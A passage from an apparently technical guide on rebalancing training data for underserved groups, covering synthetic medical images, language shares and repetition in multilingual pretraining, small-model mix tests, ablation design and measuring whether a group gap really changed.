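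Synthetic data could harm a deepfake detector, for example, if developers have too few authentic videos of one group and fill the gap with generated faces labelled "authentic". The detector may learn that signs of generation are normal for this group and then miss deepfakes of its members. If the developers instead added the generated faces only as fakes, the detector might learn to treat the group itself as suspicious.

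A test on synthetic images can't rule out such errors. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, analyse what good performance on synthetic data guarantees, assuming that the same image would have the same label in both datasets. Suppose no kind of case is more than K times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Then

extra error on real cases ≤ K × extra error on synthetic cases,

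where extra error means error above that of the best possible classifier. If a rare form of melanoma makes up 3% of real malignant lesions in group B but only 0.3% of synthetic ones, K is at least 10. An extra error of 1% on synthetic images could then mean 10% or more on real ones.

If the generator never produces the rare form, no value of K is large enough for the guarantee to hold. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then be nearly perfect on synthetic images and wrong on every real case of the missing kind. Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier as an extreme example, using 32,200 synthetic counterparts of ImageNet photographs. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images but 99.25% of the real ones. Among models trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. Synthetic results can therefore help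 to choose between models, but they can't establish that a model is safe for real patients.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Experiments differ in whether synthetic images supplement the real ones or replace them. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), a study of embryo images, adding synthetic images improved the classifiers, but accuracy fell significantly for every model tested when synthetic images replaced more than 60% of the real ones.

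The X-ray studies show that replacing real data with synthetic data can sometimes work. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that a classifier trained on a generator's output can't do better than one trained on the generator's own training data, unless the generator has also learned from other data. In Moroianu and colleagues' experiment, however, models trained only on synthetic images did worse than those trained on real images for patients from the same hospital, but better on three of the four outside collections. Synthetic images may weaken features specific to the hospital, which would help elsewhere.

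The source of the generator's information matters at least as much. The table lists the real medical images that only the generator was trained on and the main gain over using real data alone. The gains are measured differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Real medical images seen only by the generator | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ktena and colleagues, tissue | 1.8 million unlabelled, from the training hospitals | 3.2% in accuracy over colour changes alone |
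| Ktena and colleagues, X-rays | None | 5.2% in AUROC at another institution |
| Moroianu and colleagues | None | 6.5% in average AUROC |
| Ktena and colleagues, skin | Unlabelled, including the test populations | 63.5% in true positive rate in Australia |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 62,829 labelled, from the test set | Worst-group score up from 0.17 to 0.52 |

The two largest gains came from the experiments in which the generator had access to images from the test population or the test set itself. Gains were modest in the experiments without this access.

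If another hospital offers 5,000 images from group B, developers should therefore add them to the classifier's training set first. They can then train a generator on the same images and test whether adding its output improves the classifier further. If the hospital can share only a trained generator, a reasonable first attempt is to pretrain the classifier on the generator's images and fine-tune it on real ones, as long as the generator wasn't trained on images from the test patients.

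## Rebalancing data for language models

A language model learns mainly from raw text, by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labels, so the groups to balance are languages, dialects or topics instead of cells. A large model trains on trillions of tokens in one expensive run, and developers can't afford to repeat it for every mix they want to try. The imbalance is also far greater than in the skin-lesion example. In mC4, a collection of web text in about a hundred languages, English has 9.7 trillion characters, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba (*UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023).

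Setting a language's share of the training data doesn't determine how much of that share is in each of its alphabets or dialects. Serbian, for example, is written in two alphabets, and Chung and colleagues left out their results for translation into Serbian because the scores fluctuated depending on which alphabet the model happened to use.

After pretraining, developers usually tune the model on people's ratings of its answers, and groups of raters can disagree about what a good answer is. Suppose 90% of the ratings come from group A, where 60% favour a short answer over a long one, and 10% come from group B, where only 20% do. Overall, 56% of the ratings favour the short answer (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the model learns to prefer it. If both groups had equal weight, the figure would be 40% and the model would learn to prefer the long answer. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions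 would not change either result, because each depends on how much weight the groups get. To test whether a wider pool of raters changes the finished model, developers have to train one version on the original pool and another on the wider one, with the same number of ratings from each.

### A share for each language

The usual rule for pretraining makes a language's share proportional to the size of its data raised to a power:

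share = size^a / (sum of size^a over all languages).

With a = 1, the languages keep their natural proportions, and with a = 0 they all get equal shares. Several well-known multilingual models, including Google's mT5, use a power of 0.3. (Researchers often write the power as 1/τ and call τ the temperature, so 0.3 corresponds to τ = 3.33.) For three languages with 90, 9 and 1 units of text and a training budget of 100 units, the rule gives:

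| Units of text | Share of training | Times the model reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 57% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 28% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 15% | 14.7 |

This rule starts from the amount of text, whereas the formula for the best mix in the section on reweighting starts from the people the model serves. A language with many speakers and few web pages therefore still gets a small share. Chung and colleagues suggest that future methods could also consider the number of speakers.

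UniMax, their alternative, limits how many times the model may read any text. It works from the smallest language to the largest, each time dividing the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages. If a language's share would exceed the limit, it gets only what the limit allows, and the rest goes to the others. With a limit of four readings, the three languages get 4, 36 and 60 units. With a smaller budget of 50 units, they would get 4, 23 and 23, because the two larger languages have enough text for equal shares.

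Under the cap, the smallest language's share falls from 15% to 4%. This is worthwhile only if the extra passes over its data were barely improving the model's performance in that language.

### What repetition costs

With the power rule at 0.3 and a budget of a trillion tokens, a model trains on the text of the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. This repetition wastes computing time and makes the model more likely to memorise private text. It can also cause overfitting, in which loss rises on new text while it keeps falling on the training text. Chung and colleagues saw this for Yoruba in the largest of three models, slightly in the middle one and not in the smallest. When they trained the smallest for longer, it overfitted too. Tests with small models or short runs can therefore miss the problem.

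The measured benefit of the cap was modest. In the longer training run, the average score on TyDi QA, a set of questions in nine languages, was 83.1 with UniMax, 82.8 with the power rule and 81.2 with natural proportions. Each method also had its own token vocabulary, so the sampling may not explain the whole difference. But UniMax did better than the power rule on Swahili even though its model was trained on less Swahili, which suggests that the extra repetition under the power rule helped little.

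A few repetitions seem harmless. Muennighoff and colleagues found that reading text up to four times was nearly as good as having new text. For heavier repetition, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, use a formula in which U is the number of different tokens available and D, which is larger, is the number the model reads:

effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ].

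The first reading counts in full and each later one counts for less. The total cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), so if λ were 0.5, endless repetition would be worth no more than three times the original text.

In that formula, repeating data eventually stops helping but never does harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, because the measured harm grew faster than the number of repetitions. It grew most steeply for large models and small datasets, which is the usual situation when a large model is trained on a rare language.

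*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) simulated a rare language by limiting the German text in a mix with English. As repetition increased, the loss first fell and then rose sharply, though mixing in other text allowed more repetition before the loss rose. In a separate test on text quality, a larger set of slightly worse text worked better than a small, repeated set of the best text.

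For rare languages, however, low-quality text may be in the wrong language. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in one version of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, while half were in other languages. Repeating such data multiplies the errors, so developers should have native speakers check a sample before raising a language's share.

### How languages help or crowd out one another

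A small language can also gain from text in other languages. Longpre and colleagues measured this by training one model on a single language and another on an equal mix of that language and a second one. They counted the tokens that the two-language model needed to reach the loss of the single-language model, which had trained on 42 billion tokens:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the two-language model) / (tokens for the single-language model).

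Half of the mixed text is in the language of interest, so if the second language contributes nothing, the model needs twice as many tokens and the score is zero. If it needs 63 billion tokens, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5 because the second language has hindered learning.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so text in the same script does less harm on average but doesn't always help. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another hardly predicted how much it was helped in return. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of their 38-by-38 table, so developers should test important pairs themselves.

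Languages also compete for a model's limited capacity. To describe this, Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss on one language as

loss = floor + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the model's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in that language. The positive exponent means that more languages need a larger model. The small negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it borrows from the others. To serve four times as many languages without a loss of quality, developers would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language. The calculation assumes equal shares and no repetition, and few rare languages have enough text for that.

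*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With a power of 0.3, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on other languages rose by up to 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues attribute these increases to limited model capacity and to the noisy text of the smallest languages, which the power rule gives more weight.

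The two studies are compatible, because languages added in natural proportions contribute very little text and so have little effect on the model's performance in the others. The stable loss shows that performance in the larger languages didn't decline, but the model may still perform poorly in the new ones.

Another experiment by Foroutan and colleagues separates the effect of a language's share of the data from the effect of its token count. When they fixed the total number of tokens, the loss on other languages began to rise once English passed about 40% of the data. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, English could reach 60% without harming them. The amount of text in the other languages mattered more than their share, so cutting English is useful mainly when it makes room for text that the model would otherwise not be trained on.

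A mixture-of-experts design can reduce the competition. The model stores several alternative blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it gains capacity with little extra computation. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) expanded training from 12 to 200 languages without changing the amount of text in each of the original 12. The average loss on those 12 rose by 0.080 in ordinary models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts.

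Restoring the average again left some groups worse off. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, 1.92 times the computation restored the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of them still did worse than before. With 2.32 times the computation, all 50 did at least as well as before. Developers who add languages should therefore limit the loss for each existing language as well as the average loss.

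### Translated and generated text

If a language has too little text, developers can translate more into it. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with Arabic, Indic languages and multilingual models. In these experiments, models pretrained on machine-translated text did about as well on later tasks as models pretrained on text by native writers. That is a substantial benefit for a language with so little native text that a model would otherwise have to train on the same pages dozens of times.

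Translated documents are an external source of facts and arguments, in the sense used for synthetic images, but they contain much less information about how speakers of the language write. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) examined this by training small models on English text translated from 24 other languages. ("Translationese" is the distinctive style of translated text.) Models trained on better translations were better at predicting text but not at grammar. Given enough data, grammar was better when the source language resembled English in structure. Developers therefore need to test grammar separately, rather than choose a source language by translation quality alone. Results may be worse for small languages, because translation systems work best when translating into English.

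Idiom and culture are harder to supply through translation. A word-for-word translation of an English idiom can be grammatical Yoruba that no Yoruba speaker would use, and Yoruba proverbs hardly ever appear in text translated from English. Translated text also keeps the topics of its source, so a translated American news archive contains little about Nigerian elections. The same limits apply when a model writes new text in a language that was rare in its training data.

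A test set translated from English would have the same faults and so would hide them. Chung and colleagues chose TyDi QA partly because native speakers wrote its questions from scratch. Developers can use a test of this kind to compare models trained with and without the translated text, and can ask native speakers to judge a sample of each model's writing. As with synthetic images, developers should also mark translated documents and keep all the native ones.

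### Writing examples where a model is weak

Sometimes developers don't know which groups a text model serves badly. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, look for such groups automatically and estimate, before generating anything, whether more data would help:

1. Sort held-out examples into clusters that the model represents in similar ways, and pick the clusters with the most errors.
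2. Split each cluster in two. Retrain the model with one half added to its training data.
3. Measure how much accuracy rises on the other half. This is the expected benefit.
4. Measure how much accuracy falls on the whole held-out set. This is the expected harm, which they call interference.
5. Generate new examples only for clusters with a clear benefit and almost no harm.

For the last step, GPT-3 wrote sentences similar to those in a cluster, and 12 people with experience of such systems spent up to 90 minutes each labelling them. They kept the sentences that the current model got wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive and judging whether one sentence follows from another:

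| | Reviews, weak clusters | Reviews, overall | Sentence pairs, weak clusters | Sentence pairs, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 93.5 |
| Training for the worst-served cluster | 80.4 | 93.5 | 58.6 | 93.5 |
| Automatic paraphrases | 80.0 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 86.5 |
| Targeted generation | 83.0 | 94.3 | 64.9 | 93.6 |

Paraphrases, which add new wording but little new content, hurt performance in both tasks. Targeted generation raised accuracy in seven of the ten weak clusters of sentence pairs and left it unchanged in the other three. These clusters had only 88 examples on average, so the gain in any one of them is uncertain.

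The estimate of harm was most useful in a third task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Every way of clustering the questions led to high interference, and trial runs with new data brought no tangible benefit. When the researchers read the examples, they found that people had labelled similar pairs inconsistently, so the right fix was to clean the labels.

However, the estimate could miss serious harm to a small group, because He et al. compare accuracy before and after on the whole held-out set. They acknowledge that clusters can conflict and that they did not fully account for this. Developers could repeat step 4 for every group they care about, but they would need enough held-out examples from each. As with images, the method can't help a group that is missing from the generator's training data.

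### Testing mixes on small models

Laboratories choose a pretraining mix by training many small models on different mixes and picking the one that should work best in a large model. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method they developed for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For 24 topics of web text, it takes 75 small models with 30 million parameters each. The researchers fit a formula that predicts each model's results from its mix, then search for the mix with the best prediction. The search obeys a limit on repetition:

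share × total training tokens ≤ allowed readings × tokens available.

The method optimizes the average over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense. The search could therefore reduce a small language's share of the training data to almost nothing, unless the developer includes the loss on that language in the target or sets a limit on that loss.

All this works only if the mixes rank in roughly the same order in large models as in small ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls this assumption "rank invariance". The most direct test is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, the researchers checked whether the one that was better in a small model was also better in a model with a billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters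 correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Eight more elaborate methods, which extrapolated from several model sizes, were no more accurate for the same amount of computing. Accuracy depended heavily on the task, and results on some tasks were hard to predict at any model size. Predictions often improved when the researchers measured the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, because a small model may get nearly every question wrong. This raised the accuracy of predictions for two programming tasks from little better than guessing to about 80%.

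It is less clear how small a model can be. Chen, Murray and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.9 with billion-parameter models, but models with 1 million had only 0.73. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) gives more support for using the smallest models. It fitted a simple formula to 512 models with 1 million parameters and recovered most of the order at larger sizes, though the result is less certain at a billion parameters, where it checked only 64 mixes. Fitting one formula to hundreds of models probably averages out much of the noise in each.

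None of these tests used a model with more than a billion parameters, and most compared topics or whole collections of mainly English text. Raising a rare language from 1% to 2% of the mix is a much smaller change than switching collections, so small models may rank such mixes less reliably.

### When small tests mislead

Which of two data mixes works better can depend on the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a collection of web text with a more strictly deduplicated version. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed which version was better. Laboratories usually test every dataset with the same settings, then tune the large model's settings to the dataset they chose.

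Across 23 datasets, rankings from small models trained at ordinary learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from larger, individually tuned models. When the small models were trained at much lower learning rates, the correlation was above 0.92. The small models perform worse at these rates, but their rankings are more reliable, and trying the change takes no extra resources.

That remedy doesn't account for repetition, because every model in those experiments trained on its text only once. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens of available text, and developers consider giving it 2% of a training run of 1 trillion tokens. The full run would use 20 billion tokens of the language, so it would go through all the text 20 times. A test run of 10 billion tokens would use only 0.2 billion, a fifth of the text, once. The test would make the 2% share look better than it is, because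 it wouldn't repeat any of the text.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) finds that this is a major reason why developers choose the wrong mix from small tests, and that matching the repetition of the full run is enough to make the predictions accurate again. In the example, developers would keep a random 10 million tokens of the language for the test, so that the small model also reads them 20 times. The experiments combined a large web collection with a small set of encyclopedia articles or biomedical papers, so applying the result to languages is an extrapolation, although the arithmetic is the same.

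Small tests, even well-designed ones, are best used to rule out poor mixes. Developers can then train the two or three best candidates at the largest size their compute budget allows, with more than one random seed, and compare the loss for each language. Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the seed could shift a billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 2 points on most tasks, a larger difference than many changes of mix are likely to make.

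## Designing the ablation

Suppose the developers of the invented skin-lesion classifier add 1,000 new images of group B to their original 10,000, train a new model, and see B's true positive rate rise from 78% to 84%. Other changes could have raised the rate, so this doesn't show that the classifier needed images of group B. The new training set is larger, so the model may have trained for more steps. The developers may have tuned it more carefully than the old one. The new images may also come from other clinics, with better cameras or more accurate labels.

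Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from such comparisons. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes published improvements that researchers credited to new network designs but that came from better tuning. An ablation guards against this error by adding control arms, which share some of the changes but not the one under test.

### Six arms for the skin-lesion classifier

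Suppose the developers also have a generator that learned from 1,000 labelled photographs of group B at another hospital. They could train these six arms:

| Arm | Training data | True positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The 10,000 images | 78% |
| Random addition | Plus 1,000 images in the old proportions (900 of A, 100 of B) | 78.5% |
| Targeted addition | Plus 1,000 real images of B | 84% |
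| Synthetic addition | Plus 1,000 synthetic images of B | 81% |
| Reweighted | The 10,000 images, with each image of B used twice per pass | 80% |
| Generator's images | Plus the 1,000 real images that trained the generator | 83% |

The results are invented averages over several seeds. The 84% is at the favourable end of the range the learning curve gave for doubling B's images.

The targeted addition gains 6 points over the original. The random addition, which is the same size but leaves the mix unchanged, gains only 0.5 points. The other 5.5 points are due to who is in the new images, provided that both sets come from the same clinics. If the targeted images came from a new clinic, the 5.5 points would also include the effect of the clinic.

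The reweighted arm separates the effect of giving group B more weight from the effect of adding new images. Using each image of B twice gives the group 2,000 of the 11,000 images in a pass, the same share as in the targeted addition. This alone gains 2 points, so the other 4 points gained by the targeted addition come from its new images. Developers should also try other weights and compare the targeted addition with the best of them.

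Adding synthetic images does 1 point better than reweighting, 3 points worse than collecting real images, and 2 points worse than using the generator's own training images. Geng and colleagues built their study around that last comparison, which Ibrahim and colleagues left out. If the generator had learned only from the original 10,000 images, the arm that uses its training images would be the same as the original, and developers could skip it.

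They would then need another control to show whether generated images help more than simple variations of real ones. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained each generator only on the classifier's own training images. Their control added the same number of transformed copies of real images, such as cropped or mirrored versions, and trained for the same number of steps. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, one type of network scored 41.9% with real pictures alone, 46.6% with transformed copies and 51.4% with generated pictures. Transformed copies therefore gave nearly half the improvement that generated pictures did. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) repeats real images as an even simpler control.

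### Equal steps or equal passes

In each training step, a model learns from a small batch of examples, and one pass goes through the whole training set once. A larger training set needs more steps per pass, so two arms of different sizes can have equal passes or equal steps, but not both. With 10,000 and 11,000 images, the number of steps per pass differs by only 10%, but with a large synthetic dataset the difference can change the result completely.

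Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, trained models to find names, dates and other identifying details in veterinary records, so that software can remove them. There were 1,249 real notes and up to 10,382 synthetic ones. Eight passes over the real notes take about 620 steps, while eight passes over all the notes take about 5,800. Brundage therefore ran the comparison both ways, with five seeds. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of details found with the share of flagged text that is correct:

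| Share of synthetic notes | Equal passes | Equal steps (4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| 50% | 0.866 | 0.895 |
| 90% | 0.890 | 0.865 |

With the same number of passes over the data, the synthetic notes seem to raise F1 by 0.06. But the model trained only on real notes gained almost as much from longer training. With the same number of training steps, an even mix was slightly better than real notes alone, though the difference could be chance, and the 90% mix was worse.

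Equal steps can mislead in the other direction. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, taught a robot arm to put a ball in a basket, using the same number of training steps for each amount of data. The models with 200 demonstrations therefore trained on each one about 17 times less often than the models with 12. One model's success rate levelled off near 70%, and Cowling could not tell whether the model had reached its limit or needed longer training. Equal steps still suit an experiment on the value of distinct examples. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) used them so that a larger training set would add variety without adding training.

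Developers can also train the baseline for longer to check whether extra training explains a gain. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024), a baseline trained for 2,900 steps solved 4.5% of the hardest problems in an algebra task. With 3,600 steps, it solved only 2.4%. A model trained on the new data for 3,300 steps solved 14.3%, so longer training did not cause the improvement.

For the skin-lesion classifier, a reasonable plan is to give every arm the same generous maximum number of training steps and keep each arm's checkpoint that does best on held-out images. If that checkpoint is the arm's last, the arm probably needed more training.

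### Tuning, seeds and the starting model

Using identical settings for every arm can favour the original dataset, because developers probably chose those settings for it. Settings can also matter more than data. Cowling fine-tuned the same pretrained robot model in two ways that differed only in which weights could change. One succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts and the other in 130 of 200. Developers should try the same number of settings for each arm and choose among those settings using the same held-out images. They should set those images aside before training the generator. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) warns that tuning is biased when the generator has learned to imitate the data the held-out set comes from.

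Each arm also needs several seeds, which should ideally vary every random choice that could affect the result, including which 1,000 images the developers draw from a larger pool. Kua and Song used three seeds, which varied the classifier's training and the selection of synthetic images. But they trained each generator only once per training set, so they could not tell whether one type of generator was better or just had a lucky training run. Training two or three generators separately would make the results of the synthetic arm much more convincing.

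Developers should also train the original again alongside the other arms instead of reusing its result from an earlier experiment, because that result can vary between experiments. Brundage measured leakage, the share of documents in which the model misses at least one identifying detail. In two sets of runs with equal passes, the models trained only on real notes had leakage of 6.3% and 3.8%. That 2.5-point difference is far larger than the 0.3-point reduction from synthetic notes in the second set.

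Developers also have to choose between retraining from scratch and continuing from the old model. Continuing takes less compute, but it gives the new arms training that the original did not have, and the images that come last may have the most influence. To make the comparison fair, developers would have to continue training the original on its own 10,000 images for the same number of steps. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by training every model from scratch for 50 passes, and they repeated each experiment five times. Training from scratch is the better way to measure what data contribute. If the company will update its product by continuing from the old model, it should test that procedure too, because training on many images of B could lower performance on A.

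### Several doses

An arm with one amount of new data can give the wrong impression of what more or less would do. Kua and Song tested eight doses. On DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes, a standard network called ResNet-18 had these accuracies with one of their diffusion-type generators:

| Generated images per real image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 |
| 0.4 | 77.6 |
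| 1 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 80.6 |
| 8 | 82.8 |

A test at 0.4 alone would have suggested that the images were useless. But the highest dose also meant nine times as many training steps and made the seven classes more equal in size. The control with transformed copies shares both changes, and it reached 80.4% at the same dose, so roughly 2 of the 4.5 points gained did not depend on the generator. The same generated images lowered the accuracy of another type of network from 77.6% to 75.7%, so a dose that works for one model may not work for another.

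For group B, developers could try adding 250, 500 or 1,000 images. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, as in Cowling's experiment, so that the sets differ only by the images added.

### Removing one source at a time

Developers may also want to know which sources were worth paying for. Suppose the 1,000 real images of B came from two clinics, 500 from each. The true positive rate is 84% with both clinics' images, 83% with either clinic's alone, and 78% with neither. Removing one clinic at a time makes each seem to be worth only 1 point, although together they add 6. The two sets of images overlap so much that either one alone provides most of the benefit.

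The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles this overlap by averaging what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. Rolf and colleagues mention it among the ways to value data. Either clinic adds 5 points if it comes first (from 78% to 83%) and 1 point if it comes second, so each is worth 3 points, and together they account for the full 6. Two sources require four training sets, three require eight, and ten would require 1,024, so the exact method is practical only for a few sources.

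Removing a source also makes the training set smaller. If the other clinic has spare images, developers can use them to replace the removed ones. If removing a source improves results, developers should check that source for wrong labels and shortcuts.

### Combining two remedies

Two remedies that work separately may add little to each other. To find out, developers can train a two-by-two design, which contains every combination of using and not using each remedy. Suppose an arm with both the real and the synthetic images of B reaches 85%:

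| | No real images added | 1,000 real images added |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images added | 78% | 84% |
| 1,000 synthetic images added | 81% | 85% |

Synthetic images add 3 points to the original data but only 1 point once the real images are there. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

(85 − 84) − (81 − 78) = −2 points.

If the interaction were zero, the gains would add up and the combined arm would reach 87%. Because it isn't zero here, a developer who had tested synthetic images only on the original data would expect three times the benefit that the images bring after collection.

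Kua and Song trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and then doubled the training set with generated pictures. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.3% when they used a fifth of the real pictures, but fell from 94.9% to 94.4% when they used all of them. The generator trained on all the pictures imitated them more closely by the researchers' own measure, so a worse generator can't explain the lost benefit. A hospital with many images therefore can't assume that synthetic data will help as much as it helped a hospital with few.

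Developers need twice as many seeds to estimate an interaction as precisely as a single effect, because an interaction combines four averages instead of two.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Six arms with five seeds each require 30 training runs, and testing different doses and combinations requires more. Testing the arms on smaller models saves computing time, and laboratories do this when they choose data for language models. Retraining only the last layer of a network also saves time and can take minutes, but it can't show whether new images would have improved the representation beneath that layer.

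Influence estimates go further and predict the effect of single examples from a model that has already been trained. Suppose developers counted training example z once more than the other n examples. The loss on group B's test cases would change by approximately

−(1/n) · g_B · H⁻¹ · g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. The gradient for B's test cases is g_B, and the matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. If changes that lower the loss on z also lower it on B, the result is negative and z helps B.

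The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the change to the data is small. Large networks often haven't reached a minimum, and their H is so big that it has to be approximated. Adding 1,000 images to 10,000 is not a small change. Summing the estimates for single images also ignores overlap between them. If the only two photographs of a rare form of melanoma are nearly identical, removing either changes little, so both receive low estimates, but removing both could leave the model unable to recognise that form.

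Estimates can also be noisy. Averaging them over 100 training runs, as Jain and colleagues did, removes much of the saving for anyone who needs only a few arms.

Developers can test the estimates by choosing ten sets of a few hundred images, predicting the effect of removing each set, and then retraining once without each. If the sets rank in roughly the same order by predicted effect as by measured effect, the estimates are good enough to decide which images to inspect or which sources to test. Developers should still use full training runs for the arms they rely on to decide whether to buy data or release a model.

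### A plan written in advance

Six arms can be paired in 15 ways, and developers can compare each pair on several measures, so some comparison will probably look good by chance. Choosing the best seed can also make an arm look good by chance. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will average about 2.3 points above the mean, even if the new data did nothing.

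The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In another of Brundage's experiments, three quarters of the training notes were synthetic, and the share of synthetic notes containing identifying details varied. F1 was highest, at 0.888, when none of the synthetic notes contained these details, but leakage was lowest, at 3.09%, when all of them did. A hospital that needs to protect privacy should choose the set with the lowest leakage, and it is easier to agree on that criterion before anyone has seen the scores.

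A plan for the skin-lesion classifier might contain the following:

- **Main comparison:** the targeted addition against the random addition, averaged over all five seeds.
- **Main measure:** B's true positive rate, with each model's cut-off set to the original's false positive rate in B.
- **Smallest useful gain:** 3 points.
- **Tolerated loss:** half a point in A's true positive rate, and no more than one extra point in its false positive rate.
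- **Stopping rule:** collect 250 images at a time and stop at 1,000, or earlier if two batches in a row bring no gain on held-out images. Use the test set once, at the end.

The tolerated loss is small because group A supplies 900 of the 1,000 malignant lesions in the test set. A one-point loss in group A means 9 more missed cancers, while a 6-point gain in group B means only 6 fewer.

The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate from batch to batch, and developers who stop as soon as a model looks good enough will tend to stop at a lucky result. A separate test set, used only once, gives them a fair estimate of the gain. The plan should also name the intervals and tests they will use to judge whether the difference between two arms exceeds chance.

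### A checklist for other people's ablations

The same points help in judging a published result, such as Moroianu and colleagues' comparison between the classifier trained only on real chest X-rays and the one pretrained on synthetic ones.

- **Do the arms differ in only one ingredient?** No. Besides the differences in starting weights and training rounds already mentioned, the learning rate for the real images was half as high in the pretrained arm.
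- **Is there a control of the same size?** No arm added equally many transformed copies of the real X-rays, so the benefit of generation itself remains uncertain.
- **Did the arms train for equally long?** Not necessarily. Each round of training could last up to 100 passes but ended early if results on held-out images stopped improving, and the pretrained classifier's extra round used a much larger dataset.
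- **Did the generator learn from real images that the baseline lacked?** No, which makes this comparison fairer than many others.
- **Did the researchers repeat the training?** Their intervals come from resampling the test patients 1,000 times. This covers chance in who was tested, but not chance in training.
- **Did they test several doses?** They varied the synthetic images from 66,000 to 565,000 and the real ones from about 3,000 to 66,000.
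- **Are the test data real and separate?** Yes. All the test X-rays were real, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test images from the Boston hospital.
- **Does the conclusion depend on the measure?** On the Spanish collection, the gap in underdiagnosis between groups defined by sex and age narrowed by 19%, while the gap in AUROC widened by 7%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would get the wrong idea of what the synthetic images did for fairness there.

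## Measuring whether the gap really changed

In the invented example, adding 1,000 real images of group B raised B's true positive rate from 78% to 84%, while A's stayed at 90%. The gap seems to have halved, from 12 points to 6. But a different sample of test patients, another training seed or a new cut-off could produce the same change without any real improvement.

### What the test set needs

The test images should be real images from the population the classifier will serve, and they should exclude any patient whose images were used to train the classifier or the generator.

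Developers can include as many malignant lesions from B as from A in the test set, even if the groups' shares of the population differ. They can then report each group's rate separately and weight the two rates to get the average. Within each group, though, the patients should be typical of those who will use the service.

Several lesions from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. If each patient contributes m lesions, and r is the correlation between the classifier's results on lesions from the same patient, n lesions are worth about

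n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With two lesions per patient and r = 0.5, 100 lesions give only as much information as 67 independent ones. Developers can account for this with a bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the original, with repeats, and measures how much the result varies. Each draw should take a whole patient, not a single image. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) resampled whole speakers in a test of accents. This hardly changed their intervals, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 people, an average of about 1.5 each.

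### The validation circle

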